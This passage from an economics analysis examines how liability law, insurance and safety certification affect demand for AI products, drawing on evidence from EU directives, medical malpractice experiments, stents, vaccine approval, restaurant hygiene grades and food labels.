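Liability rules for AI affect the professionals who use it as well as buyers and suppliers. A consumer may recover a loss, a supplier has to allow for claims in its price, and a doctor or other professional may face a lawsuit for following an AI system's advice or for ignoring it.

### Strict liability and negligence

A supplier pays for harm under negligence law only if it took less care than it reasonably should have, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

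Suppose hospitals buy software that checks brain scans for bleeding and use it on 10,000 scans a year. Its errors cause two injuries a year, each costing the patient €500,000. Extra testing would cost €300,000 a year and prevent one of the two. Since the testing costs less than the harm it prevents, a court would probably find a supplier that skipped it negligent, so the supplier tests under either a negligence rule or strict liability. Under the negligence rule, the price rises by €30 a scan to cover the testing, and the patient bears the cost of the remaining injury. Under strict liability, the supplier pays for that injury too, and the price rises by €80 a scan.

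The hospital pays the extra €50 a scan for protection that goes to the patient. Like an employer buying a screening tool, the hospital gains only if it would otherwise have faced such claims, or if patients choose hospitals partly for this protection. It must also consider its radiologists, because a patient may sue them for missing a bleed that the software found.

### What European law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

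Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the Directive is less strict than the rule in the brain scan example.

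According to the Directive's preamble, the reform will encourage the "roll-out and uptake" of new technologies, including AI. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, so a jobseeker has no claim under the Directive against the maker of a biased screening tool, nor does a taxpayer who loses €200 through an AI assistant's mistake. The Directive could reassure buyers and raise prices for brain scan software and self-driving cars, but it can do little of either for screening tools and AI assistants.

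The gap also matters for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but that this no-fault liability will not cover lost money. It also reports that clients of the bank JPMorgan bear the losses their AI agents cause.

Another law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of a claim it would make easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the proposal included a rebuttable presumption that the AI system had caused the damage and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive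 premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. But the new Directive already treats the two alike if the AI injures someone. The stronger argument for another law concerns discrimination, financial losses and accidents during pre-market testing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a weak answer on liability because the AI Act leaves compensation to other laws.

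### Consumers and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of consumer demand because the law may blame the buyer for a crash. In *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023) told 1,524 people in China about an imaginary crash in which a distracted driver and a faulty automated system together caused a pedestrian's death. Participants said how the driver and the manufacturer should share the liability, then read how the local authority had divided it. The researchers varied the authority's division at random.

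Participants were less inclined to buy a self-driving car if the authority had put more liability on the driver than they thought right, but they were not significantly more inclined if it had put less on the driver than that. Someone who cared only about money would welcome any reduction in the driver's liability, so participants seem to have been reacting partly to fairness. If so, a law that shifts liability to manufacturers will attract buyers only up to the point people consider fair. Shifting more than that would raise the car's price without making it more attractive.

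Only the authority's decision was random, which weakens the comparison. Someone who wanted the manufacturer to bear all the liability could never be shown a decision they considered too lenient on the driver. The groups therefore differed in their opinions about liability, and may also have differed in how much they wanted a self-driving car to begin with.

A consumer survey reported by the trade magazine The Shop suggests that driver liability would reduce demand considerably. Of the respondents, 35% said they wouldn't buy a vehicle with self-driving features if the driver were liable, while 20% said it would make no difference. Another question found that 41% would rarely or never use the features in a vehicle that already had them. However, the questions didn't mention what manufacturer liability would cost drivers. If manufacturers had to pay for crashes, cars would cost more. Drivers'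 insurance might cost less, but some of the 35% might still be no better off.

In healthcare, people seem to want the professional to stay responsible. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,027 people chose between medical AI systems and preferred those that left doctors responsible for the final decision. Responsibility had the most influence on their choices (46.8%), ahead of whether the system could explain its decisions (27.3%) and how well it performed (6.6%).

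The figure for performance is low partly because every system was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to choose between a responsible doctor and a dangerous machine. People may also have taken "responsibility" to mean keeping a human in charge more than deciding whom to sue. Still, an arrangement that reassures patients may discourage doctors, who would bear the legal risk.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

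In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and had them read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version of the story, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability.

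*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The sample included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The table shows the average ratings.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
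|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the larger dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published figure for German doctors in the third row is 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

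In 2020, Americans rated either dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. When the AI agreed with the doctor, they rated the standard dose 0.68 points higher than the larger one. When it disagreed, they rated the two doses the same. The AI's support therefore protected doctors more than following standard practice did. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law may encourage doctors to follow AI advice, although legal scholars had expected the opposite.

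That protection was much weaker in 2023, when the AI's support added only 0.42 points among Americans. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but a doctor worried about a lawsuit will also care that the effect was only a third as large. Differences between the samples may explain some of the drop, because the researchers excluded about a third of participants in 2020 and nearly half in 2023, largely for failing comprehension or attention checks. People may also have become less impressed by AI advice since chatbots became common.

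Both experiments show how a doctor can reduce the risk of liability once a hospital has adopted AI. They don't show whether adopting it raises or lowers that risk, because every scenario involved an AI system.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said the legal consequences of such a miss could be worse than if no AI had been involved.

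Even so, AI could reduce a radiologist's overall risk by preventing mistakes. Suppose a radiologist working without AI would miss ten bleeds, be sued over each one and lose half the cases, or five. If AI cuts the missed bleeds to six and the radiologist loses three-quarters of the resulting lawsuits, the number of lost cases falls to 4.5, even though each mistake is harder to defend. With a less accurate system that prevented only two mistakes, the number would rise to six.

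Hospitals can also make these mistakes easier to defend by having radiologists read scans twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. In a later experiment by Bernstein and others, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI result already available. Only 53% did so if the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading takes time, which lowers demand from hospitals that want AI to save time.

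Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, warned that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because wrongly disagreeing will count against them in court. Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. Liability could therefore increase reliance on AI without improving care.

There is much less evidence on whether these risks change doctors' willingness to use AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review of research on doctors' attitudes, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability. Doctors were divided on whether they or the developers should be liable. Most said that if AI contradicted them, they would rely on their own judgement or a colleague's, the choice that mock jurors tend to penalise.

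*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study about psychiatry, reports interviews in which doctors saw legal risk in both following and rejecting an AI's recommendation. One psychiatrist thought the doctor would be at fault for trusting a machine if a patient then died by suicide. Others worried about what would happen if they disagreed with the AI.

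*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports a 2026 survey of 109 staff at one Romanian institution, including doctors, managers and lawyers. People with a more defensive attitude to legal risk were less inclined to adopt AI (a correlation of −0.31), while those who felt more confident about disclosing AI errors were more inclined to (0.38). Only 25% were familiar with the EU AI Act. The correlations fit the idea that legal fear reduces demand, but people who dislike AI for other reasons may be quicker to mention legal risk. The experiment in which managers planned less use of AI after a reminder of existing law is better evidence, because researchers assigned the reminder at random.

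### Suppliers who leave the market

Liability can reduce the supply of a product even if its maker wants to keep selling it, because the companies that supply its materials may withdraw. Galasso and Luo (2022) studied such a case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*. In the 1980s, Vitek, a small US company, made jaw implants with a material from DuPont, a large chemical company. Many of the implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also targeted material suppliers. DuPont won almost all its cases, but its legal costs far exceeded what it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by restricting or ending sales of materials for permanent implants.

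Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials did not change significantly, probably because implants were a small part of the market for those materials. These results concern supply, since patients still wanted implants but companies found it harder to get the materials to make them. Patents are only a rough measure of the products that patients lost, because many patented devices never reach the market.

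A similar problem could arise for AI built on general-purpose models. Suppose a model supplier earns €10,000 a year in profit from a start-up that makes brain scan software. If defending a lawsuit costs €500,000, and the supplier expects one every 20 years, its legal costs will average €25,000 a year. It would do better to refuse the customer, even if it expects to win every case. The supplier could raise its price to cover the cost, but the start-up may not be able to afford it.

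Under the new EU Directive, victims can sue the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the company that sold the finished product. A small software supplier can agree with the company it supplies that the company won't reclaim compensation from it, but victims can still sue the supplier directly. The risk of a shortage is probably lower for AI models than it was for implants, because several companies sell capable models and some models are free to download. In 1998, the US Congress passed a law that protected suppliers of implant materials from most of these lawsuits.

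Holding professionals liable can encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that US states that limited healthcare providers' liability later had fewer medical device patents. A likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that help them avoid mistakes. If the same holds for AI, doctors' liability could increase demand for accurate diagnostic software, while component suppliers' liability could reduce the number of companies able to sell it.

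### Limits on lawsuits with a compensation fund

The US tried to protect both buyers and suppliers of vaccines with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The Supreme Court described the background in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced only nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three US manufacturers withdrew. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

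Demand was also at risk. Many parents were already refusing vaccines for their children, and officials feared that the difficulty of getting compensation would deter more parents. Simply banning lawsuits might have kept the manufacturers in business but made parents more reluctant.

The Act therefore combined limits on lawsuits with a fund paid for by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, but they don't have to prove fault to get money from it. They can reject the fund's decision and go to court, but the law restricts what they can claim there. This makes manufacturers' costs predictable and makes it easier for families to get compensation.

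The fund's effect on demand is hard to measure because US states require vaccines for school. Parents who vaccinate their children may be obeying that rule rather than responding to the promise of compensation. The effect on supply is easier to believe, since manufacturers had named liability as a reason for leaving the market.

A fund for AI would also be harder to run. The vaccine programme has a table of recognised injuries and the period within which each must appear, which spares many families from proving the cause. An AI system that works in hospitals, cars and banks can do harm in too many ways to list in one table. A fund might work better for a single use, such as self-driving taxis, where crashes are easy to identify. If every company paid the same amount per trip, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, so the fund would need to charge more to companies with worse records.

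### Whether insurers will cover AI

Insurance can turn the small chance of a huge claim into a regular payment, so a company's willingness to use AI may depend on whether it can buy cover. Some insurers have become reluctant to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

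An insurance exclusion for AI raises the cost of using an AI product without changing its price. Suppose an employer expects its screening tool to lead to €2,000 a year in claims, which its general business policy covers. If the insurer excludes AI but charges the same premium, using the tool costs the employer €2,000 a year more, so its demand for the tool falls. Excluding claims against the tool's supplier affects supply first, because the supplier must raise its price, keep more money in reserve or stop selling.

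Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the model first, and the policy pays if performance later falls well below the original level. Armilla's chief executive argued that the cover could encourage companies worried about chatbots going wrong to adopt AI. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025, planning to combine insurance with a safety standard for AI agents and audits against it.

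An insurance policy tied to an audit could reassure buyers more than an ordinary certification label. A certifier collects its fee even if its checks are poor, at least until its reputation suffers. An insurer that relies on a poor audit has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to refuse unsafe products or charge more for them. As with warranties, though, this incentive works only for harms that somebody notices.

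No published study appears to have measured whether insured AI products win more customers. An insurer could test this by offering free cover to a random selection of suppliers' customers and comparing their renewal rate with that of the other customers. If the cover raised renewals, the insurer could then charge different premiums to see whether customers valued the cover at more than it cost.

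## Evidence from medicines, food and licensed services

Governments have checked medicines, restaurant kitchens and tradespeople for decades, so researchers can study what people bought and used when the rules changed. Most of these products are trust goods to some degree. A patient who recovers may not know whether the pill helped, and a diner who falls ill may never find out which meal caused it.

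### New medicines after 1962

Before 1962, US drug makers had to show the FDA that a new medicine was safe. That year, Congress also required them to prove that it worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the US.

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compares the years before and after the law. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 each year from 1963 to 1970. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94.

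According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without making ineffective drugs less common. He estimated that weaker competition cost consumers an extra $50 million a year in higher prices, and that the net cost of sickness and death from useful drugs never reaching patients was $300–400 million a year.

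The main objection is that the study compares one country before and after the law. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. The conclusion about ineffective drugs is also open to doubt. Peltzman judged effectiveness partly by whether doctors kept prescribing a drug once they had experience with it, but a doctor can't easily recognise a useless drug if most patients get better anyway.

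The fall in the number of new drugs is a change in supply. If the law made doctors trust new medicines more, they would have prescribed more of each one that reached the market, which a count of new drugs doesn't measure.

AI suppliers in Europe face a much lighter burden than drug makers did. Developing a new drug took about two years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. The AI Act doesn't require hiring software to go through trials like those for new drugs, though a rule that delayed an AI model by even two years would make it obsolete before launch. Peltzman's results are more relevant to AI that diagnoses disease, where regulators may ask for clinical evidence.

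### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, had a better comparison because they could observe the same products under two sets of rules. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. In Europe, a maker could sell a stent with a CE mark once a private "notified body" had checked that it was safe and performed as intended. In the US, the FDA also required proof that the stent was effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial.

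The data cover 2004 to 2013 and come from 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 in the US. The table shows how the two markets differed.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 39 | 11 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 20% | 86% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 19 months | 28 months |

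Stents sold in both Europe and the US reached Europe 10 months earlier on average. Many of the stents sold only in Europe were more than marginal products, since 23% of the stents that European doctors implanted never went on sale in the US.

The larger trials gave doctors much better information. Suppose that 10% of patients with a new stent need a repeat procedure. A trial that gave the stent to 280 patients would typically put the rate between 6.5% and 13.5%, while one that gave it to 1,313 patients would narrow the range to between 8.4% and 11.6%. If doctors knew the rate for an older stent was 12%, only the larger trial would convince them that the new one was better.

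Grennan and Town then looked at how European doctors responded to this information. Some stents already on sale in Europe were going through US trials, and cardiologists heard the results at conferences. Use of these stents in Europe rose over time and became less erratic, while use of the other stents did neither. All of the stents already had the CE mark, so doctors were responding to evidence about performance and not to a change in legal status.

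The stents in US trials were better on average from the start, perhaps because companies chose their best ones. But doctors were about equally uncertain about these stents and the others when the stents first went on sale. The comparison also follows each stent over time, so a constant difference in quality can't explain the result. A company preparing for a US launch might have promoted its stent harder in Europe, but that wouldn't obviously make use steadier.

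Grennan and Town weighed the information gained from testing against the delay it causes, using a market model in which doctors dislike uncertainty and learn from trials. Their model implies that European testing should have lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer, which would have raised the combined gains of patients and producers by 3–7%. US policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible one. If the US had tested as little as Europe did, Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off, because they were learning from American trials without paying for them.

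The model also implies that the market would shrink significantly with no testing, much as Akerlof's theory predicts. That result is less certain than the others because both regions required safety checks throughout, so the data contain no market without them. The model leaves out any effect of the rules on companies' early research, which is where Peltzman's lost drugs would have come from.

These buyers were unusually well informed. Cardiologists follow trial results closely and earn nothing extra from choosing a particular brand. A hospital that buys diagnostic AI may have similar expertise, but a small firm that buys a screening tool probably doesn't. Unlike a stent, an AI system can also behave differently after its trial because of an update.

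European doctors learned almost nothing about which stents were best from using them, because nobody systematically linked each stent to its patient's outcome. Grennan and Town estimate that monitoring after sale could raise the combined gains by 15–18% if it were free and as informative as a trial. That assumption is extreme for stents but may be less so for software, which can record its own decisions, if someone also learns how those decisions turned out.

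### Full approval of a COVID-19 vaccine

The FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021. Americans had been getting it under an emergency authorisation since the previous December, so the approval changed its legal status but not the product. The vaccine was also free, so the change was a fairly pure test of whether official approval persuades people to use a product.

In a Kaiser Family Foundation survey taken before the approval, 3 in 10 unvaccinated adults said that approval would make them more inclined to get vaccinated, ContagionLive reports.

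Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, used the previous month's US trend and vaccinations in the UK to predict how many doses Americans would have received without full approval. In the two and a half weeks after approval, Americans received 36% more doses than predicted. But they received 16% fewer first doses than predicted and 77% more doses that completed a course.

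First doses are the better measure of new demand, because someone getting a second dose had already decided to be vaccinated. The rise in completed courses may have had little to do with the approval. More Americans had started getting vaccinated in July and August as the Delta variant spread, and their second doses were due three or four weeks later. The fall in first doses could equally reflect the end of that surge in vaccinations. Neither pattern would appear in British data, because Britain's vaccination campaign was at a different stage.

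Moderna's vaccine is a closer comparison, because it was available in the same country at the same time but still had only emergency authorisation. KION's *Full FDA approval of Pfizer’s Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact* reports a US health department analysis in which daily Pfizer doses rose by 16% between 23 August and 3 September, from 575,000 to 668,000, while Moderna doses rose by 5%. If Pfizer doses would otherwise have grown as slowly as Moderna's, the approval added about 64,000 a day. Some of those people may have chosen Pfizer over Moderna, which would not raise total vaccinations. Others may have got the vaccine because their employers required it, which full approval made easier to do.

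In *COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Intentions Following US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Scherer, Parker and Gidengil (2022) surveyed people about getting vaccinated after the approval. Between 24 August and 9 September, only 19 respondents reported getting a first dose after the approval, according to Drug Topics' *COVID-19 Vaccine*. Another 45 wanted one as soon as possible, 244 were hesitant and 224 were resistant. Scherer and colleagues suspect that people who had said they were waiting for full approval were giving an acceptable excuse, or raised their demands once the approval came.

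Distrust of the government may be another reason, because an official statement that a product is safe can't do much to reassure people who distrust the officials. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Status, Attitudes, and Values among US Adults in September 2021*, 79% of unvaccinated people who were undecided were suspicious of the government, and 86% were concerned about the vaccines' safety.

A safety certificate for a popular chatbot could have the same problem. People who were easy to persuade already use the chatbot, so new users would have to come from those who are harder to persuade. The vaccine is a less useful guide to new AI products that few people have tried. It was also the subject of an intense political dispute, which is unlikely for accounting software.

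### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants provide the best evidence that publishing the result of a safety check can raise demand. In November 1997, a television report used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. Two months later, the county began to issue grade cards based on its hygiene inspections, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80–89 and a C for 70–79. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants had not displayed the results in their windows.

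Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched hygiene inspections to the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Where the law required restaurants to display the card, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. An A raised the average restaurant's revenue by nearly $15,000 a year. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

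Inspections happened at random times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that already had a card with others still waiting for one. This comparison rules out many alternative explanations, but it may exaggerate the industry's overall gain. Suppose two restaurants each take $100,000 a quarter, and the first to get an A attracts $3,000 of business from the other. Their revenues then differ by about 6%, although diners are spending no more in total. Restaurant prices in the area fell relative to those elsewhere while restaurant employment rose, which suggests there was also a real increase. Jin and Leslie call the price evidence only suggestive, partly because it also covers two neighbouring counties.

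The larger dispute is over whether the cards improved health. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

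Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. The original finding would hold only if the cards also made food safer in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether the cards could have worked so quickly across the whole region. The outbreak is the simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues add that better methods can't detect even substantial effects in these data, so the cards may still have prevented some illness.

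Critics dispute the effect on hospital admissions, not the effect on revenue. Diners apparently went to restaurants with an A, whether or not the cards made food safer. After the cards arrived, scores also bunched at exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare restaurants a B. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, also criticises how grading works in practice.

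Showing inspection results to customers seems to matter more than merely making them available. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp showed San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest. A special alert for the worst restaurants led to a further 9% fall. Letting restaurants decide whether to post their grades works less well. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 58% of inspections in an Arizona county led to a posted grade under a voluntary scheme, although the full disclosure principle predicts that nearly all restaurants would post one.

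A letter grade suits restaurants because nearly everyone wants a clean kitchen. Leslie warned that it would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want low prices and others want high quality, and insurers might aim for the grade at the expense of better care (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Buyers of AI products also differ, since a hospital and a toy maker would want very different things from the same language model.

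### Labels on genetically engineered food

In July 2016, Vermont became the only US state to enforce a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Like AI notices, these labels carry no information about safety, but opponents feared that shoppers would read them as a warning.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, found the opposite. They compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%, or 0.59 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This doesn't mean that 19% of opponents changed their minds. They suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, but did not test this.

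The estimate is also fragile, as the averages below show. People in Vermont said how strongly they opposed genetically modified ingredients in food, while people elsewhere said how worried they were that genetically modified food was a health hazard.

| Survey | Opposition in Vermont (1–5) | Concern elsewhere (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
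| November 2016, after the law | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after the law | 3.72 | 3.19 |

A simple comparison of the averages before and after the law shows a fall of 0.28 points, or about 7%. The 19% comes from a model that allows Vermont to have its own trend. Opposition there had been rising, so using this model means assuming that it would have kept rising without the labels. But March 2016 may have been an unusual month. Between the first survey and the last, opposition in Vermont fell by only 0.03 points relative to concern elsewhere. The labels probably did not increase opposition, but the evidence that they reduced it is weak.

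Sales data give a clearer picture of demand. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) examined breakfast cereal sales in US grocery stores from 2012 to 2017 and found that compulsory GMO labels had no detectable effect on demand in Vermont. Most earlier studies had relied on surveys or laboratory experiments, in which people would pay over 40% more on average to avoid genetically modified food. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* likewise found that labels made no difference to what students chose, even though the students viewed such food negatively.

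Part of the reason may be that shoppers who wanted to avoid genetically modified ingredients could already look for a voluntary label. Many products carried one, which said that an outside body had verified them as free of these ingredients. Adalja and colleagues found that demand for verified products rose while states were still debating compulsory labels, even in states that never introduced such labels. They attribute about a third of the local uptake of new verified cereals to local interest in genetically modified food, measured by Google searches. Seventeen of these cereals reached stores during the most intense debates. Their average market share was 0.65%, and would have been 0.46% without the extra attention.

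A debate about AI rules could similarly send buyers to certified or human-made alternatives before any rule applies. Sales figures that start on the day a law takes effect would not show this shift.

The surveys and the sales data both compare Vermont with other places, so they may miss any effect that the labels had everywhere. Several large food companies started labelling products nationwide in the spring of 2016, and people outside Vermont could see those labels too. Adalja and colleagues think few people outside Vermont noticed them, because the labels were inconspicuous and the companies gave them little publicity. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of AI notices in Europe, where a chatbot has to identify itself at the start of a conversation.

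### Licences in an online market

A licence to work as an electrician or a plumber sets a minimum standard and shows customers that the holder has met it. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied a large US website where people request quotes for work on their homes. The site displayed a professional's licence after verifying it, so the same person could appear without a verified licence one week and with one the next.

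Customers responded more to reviews and prices than to licences. In states with stricter licensing rules, professionals faced less competition and charged more, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the site again. This resembles the argument against standards in Leland's and Shapiro's models, where some buyers pay for quality they don't want.

However, satisfaction is a poor measure of hidden quality. Customers can judge whether an electrician was punctual and tidy, but may not discover dangerous wiring until years later. Some customers may also have assumed that everyone on the site had a licence, so they would have learned little from seeing it confirmed.

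Employers' reviews of a screening tool have the same limitation, since they can cover ease of use but not hidden bias. If employers choose by reviews and price, as the website's customers did, a safety mark will have little effect on sales unless it gives them information they care about and can't find in the reviews.

### Conditions in which demand rose

Demand rose most clearly for stents in US trials and for restaurants with an A grade. In both cases, buyers could not judge quality well themselves, trusted whoever checked it, saw the result and paid little for the checking. The other cases lacked at least one of these conditions. The table entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

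| Case | Quality hidden | Checker believable | Result visible | Cost modest | Effect on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stents in US trials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large makers | Rose |
| Hygiene grades | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Rose for A restaurants |
| Full vaccine approval | Yes | Not to many holdouts | Yes | Yes | Small at most |
| Engineered food labels | Yes | No safety check | Barely | Yes | None detected |
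| Licences for home services | Partly | Probably | Yes | Less so in strict states | Small |
| 1962 drug law | Yes | Probably | Partly | No | Not measured; supply fell |

Six cases can't establish a general law, especially when one picks the conditions after seeing the results. The evidence is strongest for visibility. Los Angeles had the same inspectors and much the same inspections before and after 1998, but revenue responded to hygiene only when customers could see the grade.

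Whether a cost is modest depends on the size of the market. A Los Angeles restaurant that wanted a better grade could pay $161 for an extra inspection, and an A could bring in thousands of dollars. US approval of a stent took about nine extra months of trials, which would cost about $14 million at an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month. A large company could recover that in a market with worldwide sales of $7.9 billion, but few start-ups that make screening tools could afford a similar cost.

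Under the AI Act, hiring software will clearly meet only the condition of hidden quality. Suppliers will assess their own tools, and the CE mark includes no grade for employers to compare. National authorities could publish their inspection findings at little extra cost, as Los Angeles did with its existing inspections. They would have to choose carefully what to measure. If a grade depended on a single test of bias, suppliers would have a reason to tune their tools to that test, and inspectors might be tempted to round up.

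## Evidence from privacy and security rules for digital products

The argument that people use more of what they trust is older than the EU AI Act. Andrus Ansip, then the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, argued that nobody would trust digital services if the law didn't protect their data, and that "without trust, people will not use" them. *The GDPR Will Not Boost Usage of Digital Services* (2018), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that opposes strict data rules, quotes him and argues the opposite. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, so researchers have had years to study its effects.

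### Whether more protection keeps adding trust

In ITIF's *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use*, McQuinn and Castro (2018) accept that basic protection can raise trust, but argue that further rules add little. They give the example of bicycle helmets, which must withstand a two-metre fall onto an anvil. A three-metre standard would hardly make cyclists feel safer, because the present one already covers most common accidents. But it would make helmets more expensive, and some people would ride without them. McQuinn and Castro think that regulation similarly raises use of digital services at first, then lowers it once the rules become too strict.

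The model of a single purchase can produce this pattern even if each rule raises trust. At €20, the tax assistant had an effective price of €50 for cautious buyers, and half of them bought it. Suppose one rule lowers their estimate of the chance of a €200 loss from 0.15 to 0.05 and adds €6 to the price. The effective price falls to €36, and 64% buy. A second rule lowers the estimate to 0.03 and adds another €6. Buyers trust the product more than they did after the first rule, but the effective price rises to €38 and the share who buy falls to 62%.

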